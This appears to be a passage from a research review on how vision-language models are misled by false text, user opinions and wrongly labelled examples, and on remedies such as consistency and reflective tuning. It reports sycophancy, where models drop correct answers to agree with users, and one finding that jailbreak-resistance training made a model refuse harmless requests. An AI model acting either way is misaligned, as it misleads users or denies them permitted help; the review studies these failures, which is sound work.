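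In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models an image and a text that led to different answers, and measured something close to the models' confidence in each. They defined a model's certainty about the image as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in its answer when it had only the image, and defined its certainty about the text in the same way. Models tended to follow whichever input they were certain about when they were uncertain about the other. When they were uncertain about both, they often gave an answer that matched neither input.

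Deng and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the imbalance in training data makes models favour text. Suppose that the training set has N text-only examples and M with images. Their upper bounds on the model's expected error contain these terms:

for inputs with images: N / (N + M) × ε

for text-only inputs: M / (N + M) × ε

Here ε is the largest possible difference between a model's expected errors on the two kinds of input. If 90% of the examples are text, the terms are 0.9ε and 0.1ε. But a higher upper bound doesn't mean the actual error is higher. The proof also assumes the model learns from all the examples together, whereas most developers train the language model first and add images later.

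Pi and colleagues also found that adding a user's opinion reduced the share of attention going to image tokens by 33% at layer 5 and 41% at layer 10, compared with 23% and 34% for text tokens. Any added text draws some attention away from the rest of the prompt, so only the difference between the image and text reductions matters here, and it is modest. This difference also doesn't show that the lost attention caused the flips.

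### Descriptions that state the answer

The text condition is also easier. Given a photograph of a boy, the model has to find his shirt among the other details and judge its colour. The description was written to answer the question, so the model only has to match "blue" with "blue". Four of the six models scored at least 780 out of 800 with descriptions and no opinion, while none scored above 730 with images.

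Deng and colleagues show how large this advantage can be on ordinary visual questions. GPT-4o answered 78% correctly from the image alone and 90% from a written description alone. Claude Sonnet scored 67% and 84%, and the open model Molmo-7B-D scored 76% and 89%.

A model can therefore change more answers about images than about text even if an opinion influences both equally. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 99% after reading a description and 80% after seeing a photograph, which are odds of 99 to 1 and 4 to 1. If a user's opinion divides both odds by ten, they become 9.9 to 1 and 0.4 to 1. The model still answers "blue" from the description but changes its answer about the photograph.

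This is consistent with Pi and colleagues' explanation, since low confidence in images produces the flip in the example. But a vague description might leave the model just as easy to sway as a photograph does. If so, the gap would reflect a weakness in handling uncertain evidence of any kind, rather than images specifically.

GPT-4o provides the best evidence that the gap is more than a difference in difficulty. Before seeing any opinion, it scored almost the same with images (677) and text (690), but it then changed 12.4% of its answers with images and 7.5% with text. Similar scores don't guarantee equal confidence, though. A score of 690 is also strangely low for questions whose answers are in the prompt, and the other five models all did better. The published image prompt asks for a single word or phrase, but the published text prompt doesn't, which may have made some of GPT-4o's replies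 hard to score.

*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) found a similar difference in newer models that reason before they answer. The experimenters began the model's reasoning with a false statement about the image. Kimi-VL-A3B, for example, correctly identified a cap in a photograph as black, but answered "red" when its reasoning began with a false statement about the cap. When the photograph was replaced with text giving the same evidence, the model answered "black" despite the false statement. Across models, replacing the image with equivalent text markedly improved recovery from the false statement.

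In this experiment's control, a neutral sentence in the same position left accuracy at 94% to 96% on questions the models were able to answer, so the content of the false statement caused most of the drop in accuracy. The control doesn't address the difference in difficulty between image and text inputs, however, because the text evidence again states what the model would otherwise have to see.

For a fairer comparison, experimenters could record the probability a model assigns to the right answer before adding any opinion, then compare only images and descriptions for which that probability is about the same. They could also make the descriptions harder, for instance by listing the clothes of several people and asking about one of them. If models still changed more answers about images, difficulty could no longer explain the difference.

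### False statements about named and pictured things

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) avoided descriptions that give away the answer, and its results point in the opposite direction. Each prompt begins with a false written statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by either the building's name or a picture of it, and then a question about where it is. The model has to recall the correct location from training.

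They built about 38,000 such prompts about celebrities, buildings and artworks, and tested seven open models. For each model, they kept only the cases in which it could identify the person or thing pictured and, without a false statement, answered the question correctly whether given the name or the picture. This left about 1,000 to 2,600 cases per model. The filter removes most of the difference in difficulty that complicates Pi and colleagues' results, although the model might still be more confident when given the name.

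The table shows how often each model gave the true answer despite the false statement, first for named and then for pictured subjects.

| Model | Celebrity's occupation | Building's country | Artwork's artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% / 25% | 2% / 83% | 6% / 37% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12% / 13% | 4% / 3% | 13% / 7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49% / 77% | 89% / 99% | 26% / 75% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 60% / 75% | 91% / 98% | 37% / 85% |
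| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26% / 61% | 22% / 35% | 4% / 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43% / 60% | 81% / 83% | 24% / 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14% / 22% | 35% / 56% | 15% / 24% |

The false statement misled most models more often when they read a name than when they saw a picture. The exception is Gemma-3-27B, which followed the false statement most of the time for both names and pictures. Its size doesn't explain this, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a difference on all three kinds of fact.

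The difference between image and text inputs depends on the type of fact. For birth years it was close to zero, because the models gave the true year at most 7% of the time with either input. It was also mostly small for an artwork's present location. Paraselli and colleagues note that the largest differences occurred for facts that models recalled well without a false statement, which suggests that a picture helps most when the model has a strong memory of the fact. Some of the other results rest on very few cases, such as Ministral-3-8B's 30-point difference on architects, which comes from only ten.

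Following the false statement isn't always a mistake in this setting, because the prompt presents it as context, with instructions to use both the context and the model's own knowledge. The results therefore show how readily a model's answers follow the prompt instead of that knowledge.

### Slow recognition

Paraselli and colleagues traced the difference to the time a model takes to recognise a picture. They studied Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B on the three kinds of fact in the table. In earlier work on recall, researchers found that MLPs in the early and middle layers add stored facts about a person or thing to the vectors at its position in the prompt, and that attention heads later pick out the fact needed to answer the question.

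The experimenters removed the MLP outputs at those positions, five layers at a time, and measured the change in the margin between the true answer and the false one. Removal moved the margin strongly towards the false answer for pictured subjects. It had much less effect for named subjects, so the MLPs were contributing little to the answer there. Either these MLPs always contribute less for names, or the false statement had suppressed their contribution.

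To find out which, Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the name to the false statement. The margin moved strongly towards the true answer, so the stored fact had still been available. They then kept the block but put back the MLP outputs from an ordinary run, in which the name could attend to the false statement. This cancelled most of the shift. The false statement therefore works largely by suppressing the MLPs that would have supplied the true fact. When they blocked attention from a picture to the false statement, the margin changed little, because the statement hadn't suppressed those MLPs much.

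Their explanation is that the models recognise a name from the first layers, but recognise the subject of a picture, such as the Eiffel Tower, only partway through the network. By then, the MLPs have already added the true fact. To test this, they took the picture's vectors from the later layers of a run without the false statement and inserted them at the first layer, so that the subject was recognisable from the start. The models then gave the true answer about as rarely as they did for names. This is probably not because the insertion confused them, since they rarely gave an answer other than the true or the false one unless the vectors came from the last few layers.

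Gemma-3-27B fits this account too. It showed little difference between names and pictures, and judging by the same interventions, the false statement suppressed its MLPs in both cases. Adding images to a language model therefore does not necessarily lead to slow recognition.

A simpler factor, ease of matching, may also contribute. A named subject appears in the same words in the false statement and the question, whereas a picture has to be matched with a name. Paraselli and colleagues tested this by also putting a picture in the false statement, such as "The person pictured is a novelist." The pattern then reversed, and models gave the true answer more often when the question used a name than when it used the same picture. The effect was weaker when the question used a different picture of the same person. A false statement seems to have the most influence when it and the question refer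 to the subject in the same form, whether word or image.

The models still gave the true answer 16 to 31 percentage points more often for pictures than for names when they first identified the subject and then reasoned in a few sentences. Reasoning made Ministral-3-8B more likely to accept the false statement, lowering its share of true answers by about 29 points for both names and pictures.

Images can make the same model easier or harder to mislead, depending on where the right answer comes from, which can explain the opposite results of the two experiments. When a user gives a wrong opinion about the colour of a shirt, the picture is the only source of the right answer, so a model that reads pictures poorly is easier to mislead. When a false statement concerns the Eiffel Tower, the right answer is in the model's weights and the picture only identifies the subject. Slow recognition then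 makes the model harder to mislead, because the false statement takes effect too late.

Neither mechanism applies directly to a misleading prefix of unrelated questions. A wrong answer about spiders or Hawaii contains no information about the Eiffel Tower, so the model can't match it with the subject of the question and suppress the stored fact in the way Paraselli and colleagues describe. Uncertainty about an image could still matter, since an uncertain model may more readily adopt the pattern in the prefix, but neither experiment tests this.

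### False text against a visible image

Other studies show a model an image together with false text, but don't test the same false text against the true fact stated in words. They measure how strongly text can override an image, but can't show whether it would override a written fact as strongly.

Deng and colleagues tested ten models on ordinary photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For the first three, they had GPT-4o write one description that led to the right answer and another, similar in structure, that led to a wrong one. They used an unrelated Wikipedia passage as a third text. In the prompt, they warned the model that the text might be wrong.

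The open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 79.5% of the questions about photographs correctly with no added text. Its accuracy was 79.4% with an unrelated passage, 92.3% with a true description and 28.7% with a false one. Adding text did no harm in itself, so the whole 51-point loss came from the content of the false description. The false description had less effect on other models. GPT-4o fell from 78.4% to 70.8%, and Claude Sonnet did slightly better with the false description than without it.

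The order of text and image also mattered. Phi3.5 followed the text more often when the text came before the image, whether the text was true, false or irrelevant. This is a reason to be cautious about misleading prefixes, which also come before the real question's image.

*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang et al.) tested 11 models on 920 multiple-choice questions that all of them had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote persuasive paragraphs in favour of a plausible wrong option. Some insisted on the wrong answer, while others argued for it, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion. After one such message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. The averages for individual models ranged from 16.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 84.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

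Every model started at 100%, so differences in initial accuracy can't explain this range. Message length doesn't explain the losses either, because accuracy stayed close to 100% when Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o neutral paragraphs of the same length. The kind of message mattered a lot for some models. GPT-4o, for example, kept 80% to 87% of its answers after the three more elaborate kinds of persuasion but only 26% after bare insistence.

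A text-only model might also lose 48 points if it read a true caption followed by the same persuasion, so the drop alone does not show that the model failed to trust the image. The results by question type give some evidence that the images were not the main weakness. The messages changed 48% of answers to questions about recognising objects and 78% of answers to questions that needed reasoning or outside knowledge. Models were easier to mislead when the picture alone did not determine the answer, although the two groups of questions may also have differed in difficulty.

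Deng and colleagues' materials contain most of what an experimenter would need to make the missing comparison. The experimenter could replace the image with the true description, add the false one, and measure how often the model chose each. The prompt would need careful wording, because a model given two equally plausible sentences has no basis for choosing the true one and might do worse than it would with the image. Pi and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the description as what the image shows and the false claim as a user's tentative opinion. The size of any difference between images and text therefore depends partly on how much authority the prompt gives each source.

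## Ways to reduce the effect

A developer can try to protect a model from false examples by changing the prompt, controlling which text the model sees at each step, or training the model further. Halawi and colleagues reduced the harm from wrongly labelled demonstrations by reading out the answer at an earlier layer and by removing the attention heads that copy labels, but both methods need access to the model's internal computations. The Gaussian mixture defence of 2022 seems to be the only remedy tested on a vision-language model given a misleading prefix. Researchers tested most of the other remedies on a false statement or a user's opinion.

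### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that some examples may be wrong. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) included such a warning in a test of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each prompt contained one to five multiple-choice questions with correct answers and one with a wrong answer, then asked that one again. The prompt told the model to ignore incorrect labels and reason step by step. GPT-3.5 still repeated the wrong answer 48% of the time, compared with 12.5% when it saw the question alone. Chua and colleagues report no results without the warning, so it may have reduced the effect, but it didn't eliminate it.

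The wording of a warning can greatly affect accuracy. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.1 images of unusual scenes, each with a false sentence about it. When told to prioritise the image if it conflicted with the text, the model answered 7.9% of the questions correctly. A stronger instruction to discard conflicting text raised this to 57.3%, and asking the model to list the visual and written evidence separately before answering raised it to 73.5%.

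### Adding examples of past mistakes

SMILE, a method that Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, developed for vision-language models, adds demonstrations instead of a warning. It works as follows:

1. The model answers every question in a labelled collection three times without demonstrations. If the majority answer is wrong, SMILE stores the example with both the right answer and the model's mistake.
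2. For a new question, SMILE selects eight or twelve demonstrations with similar images.
3. The model gives a provisional answer without demonstrations. SMILE then finds four or eight stored examples in which the model's mistake was closest in meaning to this answer.
4. These examples join the prompt with their right answers, under a heading that calls them "tricky examples that were previously confused with the predicted answer".

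If the provisional answer is "fox sparrow", for example, SMILE adds pictures that the model once mistook for fox sparrows, including some labelled "song sparrow". The prompt then contains the right answer if the new bird is also a song sparrow.

Across four models and four datasets, SMILE scored an average of 3.1 points more than CIRCLES, the strongest earlier method of choosing demonstrations. The average gain was 6.9 points on VizWiz but 1.8 on the other three datasets. On VizWiz, Zhao and Yu also changed how they labelled the examples, and replaced the model's answer with "unanswerable" whenever at least half of its demonstrations had that label. They took the CIRCLES results from earlier work, so some of the VizWiz gain may come from these changes rather than from the use of past mistakes.

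These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different parts of the method, on a dataset of bird species and on OK-VQA:

| Demonstrations | Bird species | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Similar images | 81.2% | 43.2% |
| Similar images and random past mistakes | 81.2% | 42.9% |
| Similar images and matched past mistakes | 82.6% | 47.8% |

Zhao and Yu did not test the matched examples without the heading, so the experiment doesn't directly separate the effect of marking them as tricky from the effect of their right answers. The right answers probably account for most of the gain. Random past mistakes brought no gain, so calling examples tricky is not enough. The heading also refers to a "predicted answer" that is missing from the published prompt template, so the model can't tell from the heading which answer to avoid.

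The right answers, by contrast, are often directly useful. On the bird dataset, 94% of the model's mistakes on new images confused two species it had confused before. On OK-VQA, only 3% of mistakes repeated an earlier confusion, but many were close to the right answer, such as "circle" for "round". The scoring requires an exact match, so a demonstration can raise the score just by showing which word the annotators preferred.

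For bird species with at least four examples of each kind, accuracy was 92.4% when the demonstrations were images the model had recognised and 83.3% when they were images it had got wrong. Past mistakes are therefore not better demonstrations in general. They are useful mainly because the model had recognised no images of 77 of the 200 species.

SMILE needs a labelled collection and one pass through it, which took at most 13 minutes on eight GPUs. The provisional answer and the search add less than 5% to the time per question.

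Zhao and Yu never put a wrong answer in the prompt, so they did not test whether SMILE counteracts a misleading prefix. It might, since a single correct example placed last was enough to restore the right answer in Liu's experiment with cats and dogs. But wrong labels in the collection would be a serious problem, because if a model correctly answers a mislabelled example, SMILE records the answer as a mistake and later presents the wrong label as the correction. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the model answers 80% of questions correctly, real mistakes make up about 19% of the collection and mislabelled examples nearly 5%, so about a fifth of the stored "mistakes" have wrong labels.

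Kang and Song (2024) report in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* that a method inspired by research on training with noisy labels can protect a model from losing performance when annotators have mislabeled the demonstrations.

### Describing the image before reading the text

Another approach is to have the model examine the image before it receives the false text. Lai and Huang tested this on 998 images, half ordinary and half showing unusual scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave. Each image came with a question and a sentence that was true, false or irrelevant.

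System-2 Visual Arbitration (S2VA) calls the model twice. The first call receives the image and the question, and returns a description with a confidence score. The second call receives the description, the question and the sentence, but not the image. Under its instructions, the model should favour the description if the confidence is above 0.7 and the sentence contradicts the description. The model may rely on the sentence or on general knowledge if the confidence is below 0.4 or the description says the relevant evidence isn't visible.

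The table gives accuracy on the 499 unusual images with a false sentence.

| Model | One call with image and sentence | Description scored as the answer | Two calls, both with the sentence | S2VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 54.9% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7% | 35.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
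| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

The last two columns differ only in whether the first call includes the sentence, so they isolate the effect of withholding it. Withholding it raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 points. The other 55.8 points of its 76-point gain came from the two-step procedure and its rules for weighing the evidence. A two-call version without those rules scored 11.8%, so an extra call does little without them.

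The difference between the second and last columns is the gain from adding the second call to the same description, which is 34.5 points for GPT-5.1. Lai and Huang note that this call can compare the description with the sentence, but can also turn a long description into a direct answer. The columns don't show how much each contributes to the gain.

Withholding the sentence raised accuracy by only 3 to 8 points for four of the other models and lowered Kimi's by 5. Kimi did best with a single call and a stronger instruction to trust the image (68.3%), and Qwen3-VL Instruct did best with the ordinary single call. The results also depend on which model writes the false sentences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original ones. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the unusual images, GPT-5.1 scored 68% with a single call and 85% with S2VA, while the other three models tested did better with a single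 call.

The questions make the results hard to interpret. One asks what food is usually heated in a microwave, and the expected answer is "ice cream" because the picture shows ice cream. Another asks which light is usually at the top of a traffic signal, and the expected answer is "green", even though "red" is the correct answer to the literal question.

This could explain why, with a single call, all the models except GPT-5.1 scored higher with a false sentence than with a true one or none. The single-call prompt tells the model to prioritise the image if the text conflicts with it. Only a false sentence creates this conflict, and the prompt without a sentence doesn't include the instruction. The rules in S2VA also direct the model towards the image, so part of S2VA's gain may come from making the question clearer.

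S2VA took about 1.5 times as long as a single call. It could be adapted to misleading prefixes by having the model answer without the demonstrations in the first call, then decide in the second whether they justify changing that answer, but Lai and Huang tested only single sentences. This version should protect answers the model already gets right zero-shot. It would be less useful when only the demonstrations reveal the task, as in the tests by Shabtay and colleagues.

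### Training a model to resist opinions

Pi and colleagues first tried plain fine-tuning on examples in which the user is misleading and the response gives the right answer. The models learned to resist misleading opinions, but they also stopped accepting valid corrections, because the training had rewarded keeping the original answer whatever the user said.

Their alternative, Sycophantic Reflective Tuning, uses about 30,000 examples containing misleading or corrective opinions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the example responses in three stages: describe the image, consider whether the opinion is misleading or corrective, and then answer. The table shows how often each model abandoned a right answer after a wrong opinion, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after a right one.

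| Model | Version | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | original | 13.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | plain fine-tuning | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | reflective tuning | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | original | 19.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | plain fine-tuning | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | reflective tuning | 6.6% | 25.2% |

Whether plain fine-tuning helps depends on how often the model's first answer is right. If Qwen2-VL first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a user then disputes every answer, at the rates in the table the original model ends with about 76 right answers, the plainly fine-tuned one with 81 and the reflective one with 83. If only 50 of the first answers are right, the totals are about 61, 53 and 63, so plain fine-tuning is worse than no training.

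The reflection stage matters. When Pi and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL to describe the image and answer without reflecting, it corrected only 10.2% of its wrong answers. When they only prompted the original model to follow the stages, without training it, it abandoned 35.1% of its right answers, far more than before. Writing out the reasoning also takes longer. The model answered 1,200 questions in 7 minutes 39 seconds with it and 2 minutes 9 seconds without it.

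These tests used only user opinions. The wrong answers in a few-shot prefix are to other questions and don't contradict anything the model has said, so a model trained to assess objections may not assess them.

### Consistency training

Chua and colleagues' method, bias-augmented consistency training, teaches a model to answer as it would have without the misleading text. The model first answers a question from an ordinary prompt. The experimenters then add a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option is correct, and train the model to give its original response to the new prompt, so they don't need to know the right answer. Because the suggestion is sometimes correct, the model can't succeed by always rejecting it.

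They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions, and tested it on other datasets and on eight kinds of misleading prompt that it had not seen in training. A control model received the same amount of extra training on its own responses, but without any suggestions. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favoured it. The last row also includes two tests that instead measured how often the model changed its answer.

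| Misleading feature | Original | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Same question, wrongly answered earlier in the prompt | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside the right answers in the examples, but beside a wrong option in the question | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcome of a bet matches the right answer in the examples, but not in the question | 34 | 33 | 25 |
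| Average of all eight features not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The result in the second row is the closest to the case of a misleading prefix. Consistency training cut the effect of the wrong example by more than two thirds. Based on the control, extra training alone would have achieved less than a third of that reduction. Accuracy recovered less fully, rising from 35.3% to 47.9%, while the trained model scored 59.4% on questions without misleading text.

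However, the wrong example asked the same question, so a model could go wrong by copying it and could resist by learning to distrust any answer offered for the current question, which is close to what the training taught. A block of absurd trivia doesn't contain an answer to the current question. In the tests with squares and bets, the model does have to pick up a pattern from other questions, and consistency training reduced the influence of those patterns too, but the examples had correct answers.

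Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models and added a version that trains the hidden states. It minimises the average, over layers and token positions, of

‖h(prompt with suggestion) − h₀(prompt without suggestion)‖²

where h is the hidden state of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Gemma 3 27B avoided a user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after training on outputs and 80.1% after training on hidden states. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started at 86.0%, improved to 89.2% and 86.7%. These tests used suggested answers, not wrong examples.

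The most recent evidence is less encouraging. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tests Gemma and Llama models with cues that include wrongly answered examples and the black squares. The trained Llama model differed little from the original on cues kept out of training. As the title indicates, the training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues to follow.

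The work also identifies a scoring problem that could affect any test of a misleading prefix. Both models often answered every demonstration before the real question, so a program that read only the first line scored the answer to the first demonstration instead. Whether the trained Llama model scored higher or lower than the original depended on how these lists were handled.

### The cost of ignoring examples

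A model that avoids being misled by ignoring its examples also can't learn from them. Chua and colleagues tested for this kind of damage with tasks that require the model to act against its expectations. Accuracy on Memo Trap, which asks for an unfamiliar ending to a familiar phrase, fell from 71.3% to 56.8%. On Redefine, which gives familiar symbols and words new meanings, it fell from 54.4% to 49.8%. Extra training without suggestions lowered accuracy on Memo Trap to 63.9% but did not lower it on Redefine, where it was 55.3%, so extra training alone explains only part of the damage. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model learned to ignore instructions that only looked misleading.

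The loss did not extend to every use of examples. On TruthfulQA with three correct demonstrations, GPT-3.5 scored 74% before training and about 71% afterwards, the same as the control. Irpan and colleagues also warn that models may learn to ignore too much. After they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist prompts designed to get around its safety rules, it answered 73% of harmless requests that resembled such prompts, down from 98%.

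A small gap in accuracy between correct and false demonstrations is therefore not enough to show that a remedy works. Suppose a model scores 80% without demonstrations, 86% after correct ones and 70% after false ones. One remedy makes the model ignore demonstrations, so it always scores 80% and the gap disappears. With another, it scores 85% after correct demonstrations and 78% after false ones. The second remedy gives higher average accuracy than the first if fewer than about 71% of prefixes are false. The untreated model also has higher average accuracy than the first remedy if fewer than 37.5% are false.

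Permuted labels also limit what training can do, because they can be either a mistake or a rule the user wants the model to follow. If the prompt is identical in both cases, training cannot make the model answer correctly in both.
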